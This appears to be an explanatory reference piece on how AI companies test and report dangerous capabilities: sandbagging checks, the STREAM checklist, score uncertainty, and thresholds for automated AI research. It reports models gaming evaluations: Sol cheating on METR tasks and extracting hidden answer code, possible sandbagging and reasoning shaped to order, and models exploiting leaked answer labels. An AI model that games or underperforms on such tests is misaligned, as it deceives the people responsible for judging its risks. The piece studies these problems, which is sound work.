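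To check whether a model held back during a test, companies usually review the transcripts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from the final model, two partly trained versions and a helpful-only version. Another model graded them for refusals, deliberate errors and signs that the tested model had considered either, according to Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every domain and had people read transcripts from its tests on AI research and misalignment.

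These checks work best when a model's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing, and Astra's seems to do so less well than that of its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI measured how often the models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to do so for its own purposes.

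Testers should also compare the results with evidence from outside the tests. If customers find that a model excels at repairing difficult software but it fails similar tasks in a danger test, the company should explain the difference. Another useful check is to train the model further on the test tasks, since this may bring out an ability it was withholding.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were obvious enough for OpenAI to notice and report. METR says it might worry more if later models show much less of either, because they could have learned to hide it.

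### Models that cheat

METR's June 2026 attempt to measure Sol's ability failed for a different reason: Sol cheated. METR normally gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time. Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

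The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment has a problem. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. If METR counts it as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a flaw in a test is also a skill, and a worrying one. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

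METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own test contributed little to it.

More elicitation wouldn't have fixed this, and some kinds might make it worse, since METR believes the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. A company that reports a score on such a test should therefore report how often the model cheated and how the company scored those attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February. If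 METR had published only that figure, readers would have had little reason to question it.

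## What do the published reports let an outsider check?

METR published all three versions of its time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained why they differed, so readers could see how uncertain it was. A percentage in a system card is much harder to interpret unless readers also know how many questions the test had, who graded the answers, and what score would have worried the company.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these needs into a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

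| Group | Criteria | What a good report includes | The problem if it's missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and ability of concern, the scores that would count for or against danger, a sample question and answer | Nobody can tell whether 60% is good news |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, how far graders agreed | A bad answer key or grader may explain the score |
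| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools | A low score may reflect refusals or little effort |
| Performance | 3 | Mean or best score, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Luck may explain the score |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored and under what conditions, or another comparison | The score has no scale |
| Interpretation | 5 | The verdict, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review before release, disagreements | The company can fit its verdict to the results |

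Each criterion receives one point, half a point or zero. At most 23 criteria normally apply to one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for an automatic grader.

A company usually gets half a point for reporting the basic fact and the full point for giving enough detail to judge it. To get half a point for interpreting scores, a company must state whether a result would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. To get the full point, it must name the scores that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and state whether it chose them before the test. In an invented example, a company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score would only lead to more tests.

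Under the grading criteria, a company gets half a point for naming the grading model and the full point for also disclosing whether it modified that model. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automatic graders favour answers from their own family of models, so it helps to know which model did the grading.

A company gets credit only for information in the report itself. Human scores that appear only in the academic paper that introduced the test, for example, don't count. Every criterion has the same weight, so a company loses as much for omitting a sample question as for omitting the score that would have changed its verdict. Because of this weakness, the list of gaps is more useful than the total score.

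### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, three of STREAM's creators applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time: OpenAI's on o3 (April 16), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (May 22) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 27). For most tests, two of the creators scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

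Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

The reports also varied from test to test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly on ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 on its long-form biology questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

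Each company could have improved its report by copying the others. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two reported human scores but no intervals. When the STREAM study added human scores to six of Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Google DeepMind had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts.

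OpenAI's version of the same test did not show an improvement from o1 to its successor, o3, because of its answer format. It required the model to pick a single correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

### Two biology tests from 2026

The scores below for OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench result on GPT-6 Astra are this reference's own. They are based on the text of OpenAI's September 2026 card and don't take into account any error bars in its charts.

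| Item | Credit | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and ability | Full | Novices making known threats, with hands-on lab knowledge as a bottleneck |
| Scores that would matter | Half | A threshold of 36.4%, but not whether OpenAI set it before the test |
| Sample question | None | An example of an error, but no question or answer |
| Number of questions | Full | 156 |
| Format and scoring | Half | Short answers, with no scoring rule |
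| Answer key | Half | Scientists with PhDs wrote the questions, and experts reviewed them |
| Grading (3 items) | None | No word on whether people or a model graded the answers |
| Model version | Half | Astra with its trained refusals, but not whether it was the exact release version |
| Safeguards | Half | An adjustment for refusals, but nothing on filters for this test |
| Elicitation | None | Only a general sentence about prompts and scaffolds |
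| Performance | Half | 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as successes, but not whether these are means |
| Uncertainty and runs | None | Neither |
| Other conditions | Half | Scores with and without the refusal adjustment |
| Human sample | Half | 12 experts with PhDs, but not how OpenAI recruited them |
| Human scores | Half | The 80th percentile only |
| Human conditions | None | No time limit or permitted resources |
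| Verdict | Full | Three of four tests above their thresholds, so High as a precaution |
| What would change the verdict | Half | A threshold for each test, but no rule for combining them |
| Forecast, review time, disagreements (3 items) | None | None of these |

This comes to 8 points out of 23, with 13 criteria met at least in part. That is probably better than OpenAI's best test in 2025, though readers will score it differently. The main improvement is that OpenAI now prints thresholds beside the biology scores. It also uses SecureBio's harder version of the virology test.

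A score of 48.44% on 156 questions amounts to 75.6 correct answers, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit. A reader can't tell which, because OpenAI didn't publish the scoring rule.

OpenAI's treatment of refusals matters even more on another test in the card, a set of 60 questions about knowledge people normally pick up in the laboratory. Astra answered 38 correctly, a score of 63.33%, well below the 80% threshold. Counting refusals as successes raised the score to 90%, so Astra must have refused about 16 questions. If OpenAI had excluded those questions, the score would have been 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI was right to report both figures, because they let readers work this out.

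Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 is harder to score because STREAM covers benchmarks, while this was a test in which expert teams worked with the model, and because Mowshowitz quotes only the main findings. Based on those findings, Anthropic gets full credit for reporting the number of scenarios and participants, comparing the model with an earlier one, and giving a clear verdict. It gets half credit for scoring, because the teams' reports were marked out of 10 for feasibility but the quoted passages don't include an explanation of the scale. It also gets half credit for performance, because the passages include the highest feasibility mark but not the average. It gets no credit for stating what results would have changed its verdict, an omission Mowshowitz also criticizes.

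In the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues that the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hasn't improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, the level for novel weapons. The argument is sensible, but a reader has to look up those weaknesses in the earlier card. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, OpenAI's card for a model specialised in biology, likewise omits results outside biology because they are comparable to those of GPT-5.5. Referring to earlier cards saves work, but after several releases a reader may need three or four documents to reconstruct one judgment.

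### How uncertain is a score?

Suppose a model solves 4 of 20 tasks. Its score is 20%, but a different 20 tasks of the same kind might have gone better or worse. A common way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed score, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

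If a model scores 4 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 8% to 42%. If the company's danger threshold is 30%, the model's score of 20% is below it, but the test can't show that its true success rate is also below 30%.

The same calculation applies to OpenAI's figures. Astra stayed below the threshold on only one of the four High tests, ProtocolQA, where it scored 45.37% after the refusal adjustment. With 108 questions, the interval is roughly 36% to 55%, which includes the 54% threshold. Astra might therefore have reached the threshold on all four tests with a different set of questions. OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway, so this uncertainty did not affect the classification.

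The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 protocols, and a model that knows a protocol will probably do better on all three. If the 156 questions were independent, Astra's unadjusted score of 48.44% would have an interval of about 41% to 56%, which is above the threshold of 36.4%. If the model always got all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the test would in effect have only 52 questions, and the interval would be 35% to 62%, which includes the threshold. The true interval is somewhere between these two. The adjusted score of 63.46% is clearly above the threshold in both cases. Running the test again and averaging the results would reduce the effect of chance in the model's answers, but not in the choice of protocols.

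Results from small groups of people also need an interval. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, 13 of 16 participants (81%) said they needed Mythos 5.2 to finish in time, and the interval around that share is about 57% to 93%.

### Ordinary benchmark tables

The tables companies publish at launch usually contain even less than the safety chapters. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of software development, and OpenAI's Astra scored 42.8%. Both figures come from Anthropic. If the test had 100 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points, so chance could easily explain the 6.3-point gap. If it had 1,000, the margin would be about 4 points and the lead would probably be real.

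The company also chooses which tests to include. Fable 5.2 beat several rivals on most of Anthropic's published evaluations, but this is weaker evidence than the same result would be on tests chosen by someone else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, but doesn't give the number they attempted. The Indian Express gives a more useful figure for biology, reporting that Mythos 5.2 successfully modelled 28 of 34 protein structures.

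Two testers can get different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 55.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, or 63.1% with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio left out the questions Astra refused and reported 57.8%. OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7% of the questions, so leaving those out would make OpenAI's score about 60%. The remaining gap of about two points is well within chance for a test of 322 questions, and SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra. If the treatment of refusals hadn't been explained, a reader might have taken 63.1% and 57.8% for a real disagreement.

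Companies sometimes correct the results they publish. When Anthropic rechecked Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it found 11 cases where the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Two days after publishing Fable 5's card, Anthropic corrected the effort setting reported for the model's best score on a business simulation from "max" to "high". In September, OpenAI revised Astra's results on a set of health questions after discovering a misconfiguration. These corrections are to the companies' credit, but anyone who quotes a score should note which version of the card it came from.

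Details can also expose a problem in the test itself. In a test that OpenAI was retiring, Astra had to find the one protein among five candidates that binds to a target, without being told there was only one. It scored 0.0%, far below the threshold of 30%. But a model that picked one candidate at random would presumably score about 20%, so the zero may reflect how many candidates Astra chose more than its knowledge of biology. OpenAI also disclosed that some earlier versions of the model had inferred the number of binders from a label containing "single_true", a flaw that could inflate scores.

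### What companies publish, and when

Anthropic publishes longer reports than OpenAI, the other leading company. In *GPT 5.5* (April 2026), Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops", though he found good information in OpenAI's card. Length is a poor measure of openness, since one table with the number of runs and the human scores can be more useful than twenty pages of narrative.

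Anthropic puts part of its argument in its Risk Reports rather than its cards. It expects to publish these reports only every three to six months, so that part of the argument can be older than the model, as it was for Opus 5.5.

The version that testers examined may also differ from the one customers get. According to Mowshowitz, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. That difference makes the test more cautious, but if the early version were weaker, a low score might not hold for the final model. To get full STREAM credit for tests done only on another version, a company has to estimate how that version's abilities differ from the released model's, even if only in a sentence.

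Late and missing reports were common in 2025, leaving outsiders with little or nothing to examine while people were already using the models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, published a brief first model card in April, and published the report covered in the STREAM study in June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August.

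OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model. On September 22 it added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another on agents built on Astra. Publishing an appendix is better than publishing nothing, but it makes it easier for readers to miss that a product has had much less testing of its own.

### What the law requires

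Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. The law makes it harder to justify a delay like the one with Grok 4. But a "summary" can omit the sample question, the grader and the number of runs, so a company could comply with the law and still score badly on STREAM.

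The European code of practice goes further, though mostly out of public view. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining how they ran and scored their evaluations, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how its scores compare with any human baselines. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This is close to what STREAM recommends, and random samples are better than a single example the company picked. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

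New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety policies. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois' SB 315 combines reporting with an outside audit.

These laws work best when someone can compare the public version with the full one. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a report can mislead through its choice of tests even if every sentence in it is true.

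### What companies may keep back

Under STREAM, a company can leave out sensitive information without losing credit if it gives the information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about it. California lets companies redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years.

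Published test questions could help an attacker, and they could end up in the training data of later models, which would spoil the test. A company can still publish one question with the sensitive parts blacked out. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example with the pathogen, the genetic change and the protocol steps removed, which still shows how long and technical a good answer has to be. OpenAI published a redacted biology question in 2024.

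Elicitation methods are harder to publish because the prompts and software that bring out a model's best work may be commercially valuable and could help someone misuse it. An outsider's statement would therefore be most useful here. SecureBio ran its own biology tests on Astra, which provides a second set of results but doesn't show how well OpenAI elicited the model's abilities in the company's tests.

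## Do the results support the conclusions companies draw?

A system card can report every score in full and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Until 2025 the usual conclusion was a rule-out claim, and the reasoning behind one has four steps:

1. Any model that could do the harm could also pass the test.
2. The testers brought out everything the model can do.
3. The model failed the test.
4. So the model can't do the harm.

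If the first three statements are all true, the fourth must be true. If each of the three has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only about 73%. If any of them is false, the model may well be harmless, but the test gives no reason to think so.

The first premise requires the test to be easier than causing the harm. In 2025, Anthropic argued that consistent success on some of its hacking puzzles was probably the least a model would need to be of real help in a cyberattack, since real systems run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts. This is plausible for attacks that exploit software flaws. But the premise fails if someone can cause the harm without the tested skill. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password doesn't need a model that can exploit a memory error, and people can often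 do the steps that a model is bad at.

Meta's early cyber tests show how the second premise can fail. Language models scored poorly on Meta's benchmark, and the company concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The models weren't dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was true, but its tests hadn't supported it.

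The third premise is partly a judgment, because the company decides what counts as failing. The score may also be too uncertain to show whether the model failed, as with Astra's ProtocolQA result, whose margin of error included the threshold. If a model passes, the company can't use this argument and needs a harder test or a different kind of argument.

Companies also rule out dangers by comparing models. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This conclusion holds as long as Mythos 5 was below the threshold and the evaluations cover the abilities that matter. A long chain of such comparisons is riskier, because if each model is modestly better than the last and nobody repeats the full assessment, the models can cross a threshold without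 a large improvement between any two of them.

A quick way to check any of these arguments is to ask what result would have changed the conclusion. If a report doesn't contain an answer, readers can't tell whether the test influenced the decision.

### What the 2025 reports left out

Zach Stein-Perlman's June 2025 post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined the latest reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the scores often looked high and the companies didn't explain why those scores indicated safety.

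| Company and danger | Conclusion | Published results | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices | o3 neared the maximum on one test and matched or beat experts on three | Why such scores fell short of meaningful help |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently or completely help at the key stages | Six multiple-choice tests | Human scores, and details of its open-ended testing |
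| Anthropic, biology | Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous, but Claude Sonnet 4 was not | Scores and thresholds for many tests | What the thresholds meant and which tests decided the matter |
| OpenAI, cyber | Models didn't do well enough on professional-level puzzles | Deep Research, a model for long web searches, solved 70% | What score would be well enough |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous | Fairly low scores | What its thresholds were |
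| Anthropic, cyber | Opus 4 was not dangerous | Two of four network puzzles solved, up from none | Exact results on simulated networks, where Opus 4 did "generally" better than a model that had passed two of three |

Anthropic's treatment of one biology benchmark is perhaps the most awkward example. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company wrote that models now scored too high on the benchmark for it to rule anything out. In the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic reported that the new models scored below the threshold on the same benchmark and didn't mention its earlier remark.

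Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies weren't getting the best performance out of their models. His evidence came from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. On some of these tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the model before it, but METR had already achieved 0.51 with that earlier model. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its one AI-research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

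Anthropic had already partly answered this in its card, where it attributed the difference from METR's scores to "internal infrastructural differences" and said the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the reason might be good, but he wanted Anthropic to explain it.

Stein-Perlman's criticism of the reasoning holds up well, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong. A well-informed reader could accept most of them on other grounds, for example because each model was only a little better than a predecessor that hadn't enabled any catastrophe. But that argument wasn't in the reports, and it gets weaker with each new model. In biology, test results soon affected companies' decisions more than Stein-Perlman had expected when he wondered whether any of this mattered.

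### From ruling danger out to assuming it

Under a precautionary classification, a company treats a model as having crossed a threshold because the company's tests can't rule that out. Anthropic did this for biological weapons when it released Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent in July. By August, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said their best models might have dangerous biological abilities.

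Instead of showing that the model is harmless, a company now has to show that its filters work and that attackers can't steal the model and run it without them. As of August 2025, the companies' first attempts at this varied a lot.

| Company | Evidence on its filters | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An outline of the system and fairly good evidence that it was robust | Claimed to stop organised criminals and corporate spies, but excluded many insiders |
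| OpenAI | A similar outline, with somewhat less detail | Claimed to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Almost none | Claimed SL2, a low level on RAND's scale |
| xAI | Mentioned "filters" without describing them | Claimed to stop motivated attackers other than states, without giving evidence |

Anthropic added the exclusion for insiders to its security standard just before it had to meet the standard. The precautionary classification led to stronger safeguards, but the company also made the standard easier to meet.

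The effect on releases is easiest to see in Anthropic's newest models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the company as saying that strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Without the classification, Anthropic would have had little reason to sell one model under two names.

Precaution also has drawbacks. The filters block some legitimate work. Once the safeguards are in place, the company also has less reason to find out how dangerous the model is, because a higher score changes nothing unless it reaches the next threshold.

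In biology, that next threshold is the one companies still claim to rule out. Anthropic still rules out CB-2, its level for models that can replace a scarce weapons specialist, but with less confidence than before. In June 2026, it called the judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to cross the threshold in its 2025 policy. In September, Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

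For Mythos 5.2 in November, the first premise is reasonable, since a model that could replace a specialist should help a team write a plan that graders rate above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The software problems and the 16-hour limit weaken the second premise, and the lack of a published pass mark weakens the third. The conclusion is probably right, but Anthropic accepts doubt about the higher threshold even though it treats doubt about the lower one as a reason to act.

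### The Astra decision

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI warned that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which reflected the limits of its evidence. On September 1, it went further and concluded that Astra had reached that level.

To support a positive finding, a test must be at least as hard as causing the harm, which is the opposite of the first premise. ExploitBench doesn't meet this requirement, because it uses known flaws and the Critical threshold is mainly about unknown ones. Given this and possible contamination, Astra's perfect score only weakly supports the classification, which had to rest mainly on the experts' findings.

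The evidence on Astra contributed to OpenAI's pauses in training before there was a final verdict. The company also strengthened the safeguards and added monitoring. It then judged these measures sufficient and released Astra on September 3, so the classification affected how the model was released but didn't prevent its release.

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in November on partly similar evidence. Mythos 5.2 also nearly saturated ExploitBench, but Anthropic judged that it still couldn't run whole operations by itself and develop new means of attack. Both conclusions could be correct, because the definitions differ and Astra may be better at hacking. Mowshowitz asks, as he does for biology, what results would have changed Anthropic's mind, and admits he doesn't know how to find the right answer.

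### Thresholds for automated AI research

The companies' conclusions about automated AI research changed the most during 2026. In June, every company with a threshold for this capability still reported that its models were below it. By mid-November, OpenAI had classified a model as High, and Anthropic had declared its own threshold met.

The danger lies mainly in the speed of progress. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a study, based on interviews with AI researchers, that estimated automation could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20.

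| Company | First way to reach a threshold | Second way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Progress doubles, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase |
| OpenAI | High: a model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months |
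| Google DeepMind (2025) | The use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | A model could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost |
| Meta | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| xAI | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |

The first three companies each have one threshold, or part of one, for what a model can do and another for how fast the company's research is moving. Tests of a single model suit the first kind but are poor evidence about the second, because AI could double the pace of research while every model still needed a human researcher to work with it.

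### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI relied mainly on internal tests of coding, debugging and answering research questions. One set, in use since 2025, is built from 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. These are a sensible source of questions because a model as useful as a very good engineer should solve a fair share of the problems that real engineers got stuck on. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 fell short of that standard.

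This inference has a gap, because the High threshold is about how much the model helps every researcher, and a model can be very helpful without finishing a hard task alone. An engineer who gets a draft in ten minutes and spends an hour correcting it may have saved a day, but an automated grader would mark the draft as a failure. Surveys or measurements of staff output would fit the threshold's wording better, although they also have serious problems.

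In November, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High but not GPT-6.2 Sol. The two came out on the same day, so the difference must reflect what each model can do rather than how fast OpenAI is moving. The High classification calls for tighter security under OpenAI's framework, and it is consistent with the company's public aims. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

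Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on RE-Bench and reported that it stayed below the alert threshold. RE-Bench has seven tasks, such as making a training program run faster, and METR has compared models on them with human experts who had up to eight hours. A model that couldn't do this kind of work would be unlikely to replace a Google research team, so the test can support ruling out the automation level. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, which depends on how Google's researchers use their models. Given the jump from 0.15 to 0.72 in 2025, readers also need to know how many attempts the score allows. Google DeepMind has since released Gemini 4 Argon, so this result applies to its previous flagship.

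Meta tested Muse Spark on AI-research benchmarks. But Meta's framework doesn't treat automated research as a separate danger, so it is unclear what the company would have done about a high score. xAI reported no AI-research tests, and the Future of Life Institute also found no procedure at xAI linking a breach of any threshold to a release decision.

### How Anthropic's argument changed

Anthropic's first argument of 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6. Its February risk report cited the survey to support the conclusion that risk from automated research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the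 argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. The first premise therefore fails, because Anthropic had shown, at best, that Claude couldn't replace its researchers, and the danger could arise without that.

Measuring output seems better than asking people, but it has problems. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who disagrees with some of his colleagues on this, argued that under standard economic models coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, but he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

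A simple model shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose research output grows with the amount of code raised to some power *a*. Eight times the code then multiplies output by

$$8^a$$

which is 2 when *a* is one third, about 2.8 when it is one half, and only about 1.5 when it is one fifth. If the new code is wordier or less useful, the gain is smaller. And even a real doubling of researchers' output might not double progress, because experiments also need chips. Anthropic's policy makes the same distinction between productivity and progress.

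The policy defines a doubling as one year in which AI improves as much as it would have in two years at the old pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the conditions. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects all of this.

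To measure how fast its models are improving, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Mowshowitz says a five-point rise roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task. The company fits a line to its models' scores over time and checks whether the line has become steeper.

In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its scientists and engineers and that the model's effect on the pace of progress was below the threshold. The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI hadn't caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

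METR checked this section of the risk report against a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. "Less than 2" is accurate, but a reader would probably have assumed a number further below 2. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

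### One estimate, two verdicts

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark scores and computing records and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

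The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees gave their answers little thought and individual speed is different from the speed of the whole company.

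METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI contributed 0.72 of that 0.9 gain. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace.

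This matters because Anthropic has described the test in two ways. Under its policy, the test is met if the total has doubled and AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase. In the September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", which could mean that AI must cause the whole doubling. On METR's numbers, Anthropic is very close to the threshold under the first reading and some distance from it under the second.

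The table shows how the published verdicts developed.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimated pace compared with before | Verdict on the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 | Not reached |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 | Not reached |
| November 5 | METR's study | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | No official verdict |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Not reached, but uncertain |
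| November 10 | Amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale | None given | Reached, based on expectations |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

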